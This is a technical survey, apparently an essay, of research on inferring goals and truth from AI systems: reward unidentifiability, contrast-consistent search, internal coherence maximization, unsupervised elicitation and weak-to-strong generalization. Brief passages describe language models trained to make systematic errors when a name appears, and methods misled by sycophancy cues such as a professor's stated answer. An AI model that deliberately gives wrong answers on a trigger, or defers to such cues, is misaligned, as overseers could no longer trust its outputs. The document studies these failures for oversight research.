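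In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent favoured colour over shape, going for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third maze task, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile, although key collection as a goal didn't fit the training data perfectly. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

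### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

The designers of CoinRun could write down the intended goal as a reward. This is much harder for a household robot, so researchers often have the robot infer the reward from human demonstrations, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations.

Some of the differences between these functions don't matter. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the unit, and that adding the same amount to every state gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This assumes a task that doesn't end. In CoinRun, an extra reward for every time step would encourage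 the agent to delay reaching the coin. A reward of zero everywhere also fits anything a person does, because it makes no action better than another. Amin and Singh set that case aside because no observation can rule it out.

*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, is a larger family of harmless changes. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its potential. For each step from a state s to a state s′, the new reward is

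R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, one square has potential 0, and the square to its right has potential 1. A step to the right earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. A step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the two bonuses cancel.

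Over a whole play, all the intermediate potentials cancel in this way. If the potential is zero wherever play can end, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the best behaviour stays the same. A plain bonus for every step to the right could change the best behaviour, because an agent could keep collecting it by walking back and forth.

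Shaping stays harmless when the effects of actions change, but only if the robot stores the bonus for each pair of states. If it stores one average bonus for each state and action, that average depends on where the action used to lead and can mislead the robot once the action leads somewhere else.

Some reward functions agree in one environment and differ in another. Someone watching an expert play ordinary CoinRun can't tell whether the expert wants the coin or the end of the level, but a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along would show which. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*. They prove that an observer who can design environments freely can remove it with a small, logarithmic number of environments.

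So few choices can be enough because each one can halve the remaining range, as in the search along a line. Suppose a person's worst outcome has value 0 and the best has value 1. To find the value of a third outcome, an observer offers the person a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The choice shows whether the value is above or below 1/2, and gambles with other odds narrow it down further. An observer with a fixed list of environments has less freedom, but Amin and Singh show that choosing greedily from the list is within logarithmic factors of optimal.

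Whether an ambiguity matters also depends on what people want to use the reward for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities remain with unlimited data of several kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action, and which uses they affect. Shaping, for example, changes the total reward for a play by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so comparing complete plays can reveal it only if they start from different states. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a robot that only has to choose its next move, because the amount is the same whichever move it chooses.

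### A person's goals and a person's mistakes

Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

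A person who carries a cup of coffee across a room without spilling any may want to keep the coffee in the cup and be good at it, or may want to spill it and be consistently bad at spilling. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so this is a symmetry, like swapping the names of two digits. Watching the same person in more rooms doesn't break it. Some degenerate explanations fit anyone's behaviour, such as that the person has no goals and simply behaves this way, or that at each moment they want exactly the action they take.

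The simplest explanation is probably not the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By that measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, because putting a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward takes very little code. The degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, since it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate and for wine.

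The argument about reversal is the stronger part, because it needs little more than the minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account must be much longer, and they support this with examples such as cultural differences in what people consider rational. Program length also depends on the programming language. They concede that some contrived languages would make the realistic account the shortest, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

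People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't be learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. One option is to assume that people are roughly rational and use data to correct the details. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. It starts with a planner that makes random errors but tends to choose better options, then adapts it to a systematically irrational agent.

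Another option is to ask the person. Answers are behaviour too, so in principle someone's planner could make them say the opposite of what they want. Designers therefore have to assume that answers are usually sincere and correct. One answer to "Do you want the coffee to stay in the cup?" then settles whether the person's goals are the reverse of what they seem. A few labels can settle this where unlimited observation couldn't, but only because of that assumption.

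### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

A milder version of this problem comes up whenever a person teaches a robot by guiding its arm. Suppose the person keeps a coffee cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the distance, or may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of the task, such as distance to the laptop, a weight θ for how much it matters to the person. They also give it an attention level β for how consistently the person handled it. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

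exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i added up over the movement. The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ, so if the attention level is zero, every weight fits equally well. Merker and colleagues don't allow β to be negative. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since it excludes people who consistently work against their own goals.

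Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that varied a lot across the demonstrations. It names them, for instance by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations with four relevant features, the robot started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of them, then received up to five more. For comparison, the researchers also had the robot ask about randomly chosen features.

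Targeted requests did better than random ones in all four cases when one feature was open. They still did better with two open features, though by varying amounts. Part of the advantage is that random requests can miss the open feature. If one of four features is open, a random request names it a quarter of the time, and five independent random requests all miss it 24% of the time.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range from the worst test movement to the best. The other two conditions worsened it by 0.018 and 0.016. No condition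 used random questions, and the robot always named the right feature.

Most of this small gain came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. The robot had told people which feature to focus on, so it could rely on these demonstrations mainly for that feature. When it gave all demonstrations and features equal weight, naming the feature made the reward worse by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

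Choosing between two movements takes less physical effort than guiding an arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two movements and asks which one the person prefers. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, assumes weights near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant, and treats the open features' weights as unknown. It then chooses the pair whose comparison should be most informative about the weights. This is active querying, as with the bird photographs. The chosen pairs tend to differ in the open features.

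The simulations again began with 10 demonstrations and left one or two relevant features open. Across 20 combinations of scenes and open features, the method outperformed standard active querying by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person. The method also recovered the reward faster than random querying. The demonstrations and the language model had already settled most of the eight weights. Five answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, far too few to find all eight weights from scratch.

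In a second study, 12 people each answered 10 questions per task, for two tasks under each of four conditions. Starting from the corrected weights improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to look at. Doing both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. This study had no random questions either, and the robot received the correct list of open features.

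In simulations with one open feature, though, the benefit of directing attention to that feature faded after the first few questions, because the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

A person can also tell the robot which features matter without being asked. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, and training penalises the reward function if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward. The robot asks no questions, so there is no comparison with random ones. The method worked well with five demonstrations per preference, while a method that used the instruction only as an additional input needed 4.7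 times as much data on average.

In the simulated task, a person could want more of, want less of, or be indifferent to each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences if we exclude indifference to all five. Identifying one of them takes at least eight yes/no answers. A single sentence can also identify it if the sentence names every relevant feature and says whether the person wants more or less of each.

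People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and suggest what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The model also made errors when listing which numbers were relevant. It was therefore better to penalise the reward function for relying on numbers missing from the lists than to delete them, since the reward function can't use a deleted number even if it is relevant.

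### How a known symmetry replaces feedback

Knowing something about the reward in advance can also save questions. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) give a formula for the ambiguity that remains after a person has given feedback:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V).

V is the set of reward weights that prior knowledge allows. E maps weights to the feedback a person would give, so ker(E) contains all changes to the weights that leave the feedback the same. Λ maps the changes that are in both V and ker(E) to differences in the value of actual behaviour. If these differences are all zero, the feedback determines the reward.

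Lang and Forré give the example of a child, Alice, who judges stories by rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her score for a story is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. Her scores for four suitably chosen stories determine all four weights.

Now suppose Alice scores only three stories, with strengths (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0, 2), and gives them −3, 1 and 4. The last two scores imply a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons, and the first then gives −2 for rule-breaking. None of the stories is scary, so the weight for scariness could be anything. But if we know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the weight must be 1, and we don't need a fourth story to find it. If that symmetry doesn't hold for Alice, the calculation will still give an answer, and we won't be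 able to tell from her three scores that it is wrong.

A second example has a 2×2 grid with a movable hand and a button. The true reward is for pressing while the hand is on the button. The evaluator watches from below and can see which column the hand and the button are in, but not which row. There are 16 arrangements, and in principle pressing could have a different reward in each. Adding 1 to the reward in one arrangement and subtracting 1 in its upside-down mirror image would leave all the evaluator's feedback unchanged, so the feedback can't rule out the resulting reward function.

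If people know that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the reward, only three cases remain: the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally across from it. Lang and Forré show that the feedback then determines the reward for all three. Symmetry caused the ambiguity in the digit puzzles, but it helps here because knowing that the intended reward is symmetric rules out every rival that isn't.

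### Features that no question can reach

Feedback can leave a feature's weight undetermined because the evaluator missed the feature. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in the only piece that has one. The ratings then place no limit on the weight for vulnerabilities, so a reward function that gives them a positive weight fits the ratings perfectly well. One more piece of code, with a vulnerability that the person notices, is enough to determine the weight, but the calculation also requires knowing that the person missed the first vulnerability.

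Both robots that asked questions started with a list of possible features, which sets a similar limit. Suppose a person cares how fast the cup moves, but speed isn't on the list. If two movements differ only in speed, the robot's model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred whatever the weights are, so the person's answer can't change the weights. If the movements also differ in distance to the laptop, the robot will attribute the preference to that distance. If the faster movements happen to pass closer to the laptop, more questions will only make the robot more confident in the wrong weight.

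Language doesn't remove this limit. The 19 numbers in Hwang and colleagues' experiments describe positions and rotations, so none of them corresponds to an instruction to move slowly. A language model can also remove a feature before the robot asks its first question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues told the model to keep only features that a typical person would consider necessary, and to drop a feature if its effect was unclear. Most people then have fewer questions to answer, but the robot would never ask someone with an unusual concern about that concern.

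## True statements or merely a prominent feature of the text

The household robots could learn only about features that somebody had listed. A language model has already learned many features from its training text, and one of them may be whether a statement is true. If so, people would only have to pick out that feature from the others, rather than teach the model what truth is. This would help most with questions that people can't answer reliably, because nobody can supply correct labels for those.

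In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for such a feature without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, works on a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

### A loss that can't tell true from false

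The method works as follows:

1. A program writes out each yes/no question twice, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*.
2. The language model processes both texts, and the program records the activations at the end of each.
3. The program subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
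4. A *probe*, which is a small classifier, turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
5. The answer to the question is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

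Suppose we swap "true" and "false" by replacing every probability p with 1 − p. If a pair is consistent, so that p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, this only makes p⁺ and p⁻ trade places. The first term stays at zero, and the smaller of the two numbers stays the same. A probe that gives 0.9 to every true statement therefore has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 to every false statement. The two unnamed piles of pictures have the same symmetry.

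For inconsistent pairs, the original loss is slightly lower when the probabilities are low. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, but the swap turns them into 0.1 and 0.8, which give a loss of 0.02. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) removes this asymmetry by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the minimum, so that the swap never changes the loss.

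If a probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly, one reliable label is enough to show which side is true. Burns and colleagues used the test labels for this instead. They scored each probe under both possible assignments of true and false and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that got 30% right counted as 70%, and no probe could score below 50%. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same. This method uses little information from the labels, but it still requires them.

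Real probes make mistakes, so one label isn't quite enough. If a probe sorts 71% of questions correctly, a correct label on one random question has a 29% chance of leading us to read the probe's two outputs the wrong way round. A majority vote over 15 labels reduces that chance to 4%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which side of a probe is true and which is false without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. The side where the probe puts that combined claim is therefore the false side. This method requires the model to evaluate combined claims correctly.

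The search was tested on ten sets of questions and six language models, all from 2022 or earlier. One model had already trained on most of the questions, so the averages exclude it. The search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. Logistic regression, an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations with up to 600 labels per set, reached 83.7%.

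When a prompt began with a series of absurd answers, one model's direct accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy stayed above 80%. Beginning the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the model imitating the absurd answers while its activations still held the truth.

### Any yes/no feature fits equally well

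Settling the swap is enough only if there are no candidates besides truth and its reverse. Farquhar and colleagues prove that many other probes also minimize the loss. Let h be any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. For a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that sorts questions by whether they have an even number of letters therefore has the lowest possible loss.

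Their second theorem shows that reversing any probe's answers on any chosen set of questions leaves the symmetric version of the loss unchanged. The answer to each question can therefore flip separately, like the independent pairs of digits, so if we had only the loss, we would need a label for every question.

A linear probe can't produce most of these patterns from a weighted sum of activations. The theorems show that the rival functions exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training finds them. That depends on inductive bias, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which features the probes learned.

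In one experiment, researchers trained 50 probes from different random starting points on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did well on the ordinary prompts. When the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that don't use logical consistency also picked up the random words, but logistic regression with labels still worked well.

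A label can't repair such a probe. If a person labels one "Banana" review as positive, the probe will call every "Banana" review positive.

The probe can use the extra word even though both texts in a pair end with the same one. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests this is because models may represent combinations of features, such as "positive, then Banana", in directions of their own. Suppose this adds an amount a to the difference between the two texts in "Banana" pairs and b in "Shed" pairs. Subtracting the overall average removes (a + b)/2, which leaves (a − b)/2 in "Banana" pairs and the exact opposite in "Shed" pairs. The probe looks for differences that are opposite in this way.

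They also show why the loss favours salient features, by which they mean directions in which the activations vary a lot. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction. After the averages are gone, the variance of their difference is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

When two texts lie far from zero and on opposite sides of it along some direction, a probe along that direction gives confident and opposite answers. Its loss is therefore low whatever the direction represents.

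Laurito and colleagues address this by grouping similar pairs first, then subtracting a separate average within each group. If the groups match the two words, the subtraction removes this kind of difference between "Banana" and "Shed". On the language model Mistral-7B, the method raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression. The method requires no labels or knowledge of which words are distracting.

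The method doesn't address a more realistic rival concept, somebody's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues also inserted sentences such as "Alice thinks it is positive" at random, and the probes mostly predicted what Alice thought. But the probes may not have detected a representation of Alice's beliefs, because a probe that only checked whether the last word of the prompt matched Alice's word would give the same results.

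### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use more of what a model has learned. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together. It gives a set of labels the score

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its proposed label, and P is the probability that the language model gives to that label, given the other examples and their labels. The sum is high if the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognise. The constant α sets the balance between this sum and the penalty for contradictions. Without the penalty, the program could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

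Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled correct. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on.

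Unlike contrast-consistent search, this method has a way to distinguish correct labels from the same labels reversed. Its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned, so correct labels should be more predictable than reversed ones. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted models with the labels the method had found. The comparison in the third column used correct labels, except in the task of choosing between replies, where it used one person's judgment of each pair. For contrast-consistent search, they again chose whichever way of assigning "true" and "false" to the two groups scored better.

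| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the method found an ability in the model that their labels couldn't have conveyed. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, though it did worse on maths and code. People still wrote the description of what the labels should mean, which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

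Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that these tasks may be easier than they look. In choosing the better reply, a model given a single example with a random label scored within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. The example apparently only showed the model what kind of answer to give. On the maths solutions, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Two rounds of *bootstrapping*, which feeds the model's own answers back to it as labels, closed much of that gap.

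The result on misconceptions may also be partly due to a leak of the correct labels. The check for contradictions in that task used them to determine which answers to a question should get the same label. That left only two possible labelings for each question, one the reverse of the other, and a single obviously false answer could show which was correct.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. In one run on the pairs of replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. A person without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop it. The match with correct labels held for training sets of up to about 2,600 examples. With more than ten times as many correct labels, accuracy rose by about ten points on maths and replies, while the simple label-free methods gained much less or got worse. Shrivastava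 and colleagues didn't test internal coherence maximization at that size.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their own method fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing.

Nothing in the task makes a preference for poems about the sun more likely than one for poems about rain, even though the sun is easy to detect and a person could explain the preference in one sentence. Neither preference has much to do with a model's concept of a good poem. Searching for coherent labels can find a concept the model already associates with the task, but it can't reveal that a particular person wants something else.

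Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, provide a theory that connects this to the number of labels. They rate a complete set of answers by its accuracy on N labelled examples, minus the penalty

√[(2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

Here δ is the accepted risk of failure, and b is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the pretrained model's probabilities. If the model gives a set of answers a probability of 1 in 1,024, b is 10. Keeping the penalty at 0.1 with a 5% risk of failure then takes about 1,300 labels, compared with about 10,300 if b is 100. These numbers come from a worst-case guarantee and are much too high for planning, but they show how more labels can make up for a concept's low probability under the model.

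Qiu and colleagues prove that this guarantee is best when the expectations come as close as possible to the process that produced the correct answers. A pretrained model is usually the best approximation available. In their account, the supervision in a label-free method comes from pretraining. For the sun poems, pretraining gave the model no reason to choose the right rule.

### When the prompt asks for the less salient feature

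The sun preference was hidden from the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the prompt clearly names the intended concept but another feature is more prominent.

Their first set of tests used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The task was to pick the correct one. In each pair they chose a solution at random and gave it one of three cues:

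- For *sycophancy*, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution.
- For punctuation, the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- For tense, the chosen solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

None of these cues had anything to do with which solution was correct. Canavan and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With the professor's opinion in the prompt, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue, and within 2 with the tense cue. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three cues. They tried Laurito and colleagues' grouping method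 against it, with little success.

The other tests used features that occur naturally. In LIAR, a collection of political statements, each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another, uncorrelated label for whether it leans left or right. When prompted for political leaning, every method gave answers that fitted political leaning better than factual correctness. Nearly every method still did so when prompted for factual correctness. Similarly, when prompted to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

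A person supplies information through the wording of a prompt, but for these methods it often wasn't enough. As with the birds, the failure would be hard to detect from the method's own score, since answers based on political leaning can be perfectly consistent. To find it, someone has to label statements for which political leaning and accuracy give different answers.

Canavan and colleagues compared these methods with two that used correct labels for the task itself. One put labelled examples in the prompt, and the other trained a probe on labelled activations. They treated both as upper limits on performance, because the labels identify the feature to use. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a prompt. Linear probes trained on labels usually still recovered the correct answers from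 these models' activations, especially in the middle layers.

Another problem besides salience arose when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, because "this claim is true" and "this text ends with the word True" then applied to the same texts. Subtracting the averages is supposed to remove the second distinction, so it should remove the first too, and the probes did get much worse. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect.

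In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods should have been unsure about the opinions, but they were about as confident about them as about the maths. Contrast-consistent search learned to tell maths from politics. According to a shorter account of the experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping ended up treating all the politically liberal answers as correct.

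### Labels on easier questions

If people can't label the hard questions, they can label easy ones and hope that the model applies the same concept to the hard ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder tasks. Such labels take little effort to produce and are almost always right, and they rule out a probe that swaps true and false.

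Labelled easy statements do little to separate truth from other concepts that fit the labels equally well. For a comparison of two numbers, "true", "what most people believe" and "what a professor would say" all give the same answer. Questions are easy partly because nobody disagrees about them, so few easy examples distinguish these concepts. In the tests, the professor's opinion also reduced the easy-to-hard probe's accuracy, and the probe tracked political leaning and toxicity, as most of the others did. Adding more sets of easy statements made little difference in preliminary tests on the maths problems.

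Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains one probe to minimise both its errors on labelled easy statements and the contrast-consistent loss, which needs no labels, on hard ones. The contrast-consistent loss should lead the probe to features that matter in the hard questions, and the easy labels should exclude those unrelated to truth.

The second remedy uses an *ensemble* of 128 or 256 directions, either random or those along which the activations vary most. The program adds up their outputs, in the hope that at least one direction tracks the intended concept. One version gives each direction a positive or negative sign so that it agrees with the majority so far. Another combines the two remedies by giving more weight to directions that do well on the easy statements.

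Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. Ensembles of the high-variance directions were the only methods whose answers on LIAR matched factual accuracy more closely than political leaning, but they failed on the online comments.

### Choosing from a short list

Burns has suggested that label-free search could help even if truth isn't the most prominent feature that satisfies the consistency conditions. There may be only a few such features, in which case a search could list them and people would only have to identify which one is truth. This is the same idea as training several heads and using labels to choose between them.

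Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These sets of beliefs are each roughly as consistent as the truth, so more logical conditions wouldn't rule them out.

A long list of candidates isn't a serious obstacle by itself, because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Lee and colleagues' bound for choosing among heads implies that about 430 labels are enough to find the best of 128 probes if it is 20 percentage points more accurate than the next best. That is only somewhat fewer than the 600 labels Burns and colleagues used for logistic regression.

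The right feature also has to be on the list, and some evidence suggests that it can be. In the "Banana" experiment, the three directions with the most variance showed both the random words and, less clearly, the sentiment of the reviews. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the probes copied her wrong answers, and most of the others answered correctly. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so a person could have trained several, labelled a few texts about companies, and kept one that got them right. But this was an artificial case with one rival feature, and the researchers knew where to look for it.

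Of these experiments, the ensembles of Canavan and colleagues come closest to testing the short list, but they weight the candidates and don't really choose among them. Suppose one of 128 directions ranks 90% of the easy pairs correctly and the other 127 do no better than chance. The weighting formula gives the good direction about 55 times the weight of each of the others, but that is only 30% of the total weight. The easy statements are also a poor basis for choosing, as explained above. A direct test would collect candidate directions without labels, ask people about hard questions on which the candidates disagree, keep the best candidate, and compare it with a probe trained on the same number of labels.

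Even a successful test of that kind would not rule out that the feature represents what specialists believe rather than what is true. Labels on popular misconceptions that specialists know to be wrong can separate truth from common belief, but a feature for specialist belief would agree with every label the specialists give, including any mistaken ones. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that label-free methods may fail in the same way where people's beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. A feature for truth and a feature for specialist belief may differ on questions that nobody can answer yet, but nobody can supply the labels that would show the difference.

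## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

If specialists label the training data, their mistakes go into the labels. A model that can do the task better than the specialists might copy those mistakes, or the labels might only indicate which of its existing skills to use. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested which happens by using a small language model in place of the specialists. They worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns had earlier led the work on contrast-consistent search.

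### GPT-4 with labels from a much smaller model

The experiment has three steps:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The supervisor labels new examples, and the researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the *student*, on those labels.
3. For comparison, the researchers fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

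The *performance gap recovered* measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 50% of the gap. This share is zero if the student only matches its supervisor. Doing better than the supervisor is called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

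A student can recover a smaller share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling and still be more accurate. In one test, AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer networks and got 56.6% right. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 58% of the gap. The larger one reached 64.2% but recovered only 42%, because its ceiling was 74.9%.

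For the main experiments, Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. Some supervisors were only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
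| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% with some larger ones | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First fine-tuning the student on the replies without the preferences |

On chess puzzles, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students less accurate than the same models without fine-tuning. The poor result on chatbot replies also matters because companies use such predictions to train their assistants.

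The *confidence loss* lets the student's own answer count as part of the label. In place of the supervisor's probability, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer,

where the program rounds the student's answer to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "no". If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so the training now favours "no". The program starts with α at zero and raises it over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to pick up the task from the supervisor.

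With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. The loss also used a little information that the weak labels didn't supply. The researchers had balanced the questions so that half the correct answers were "yes", and the program set its rounding threshold to match.

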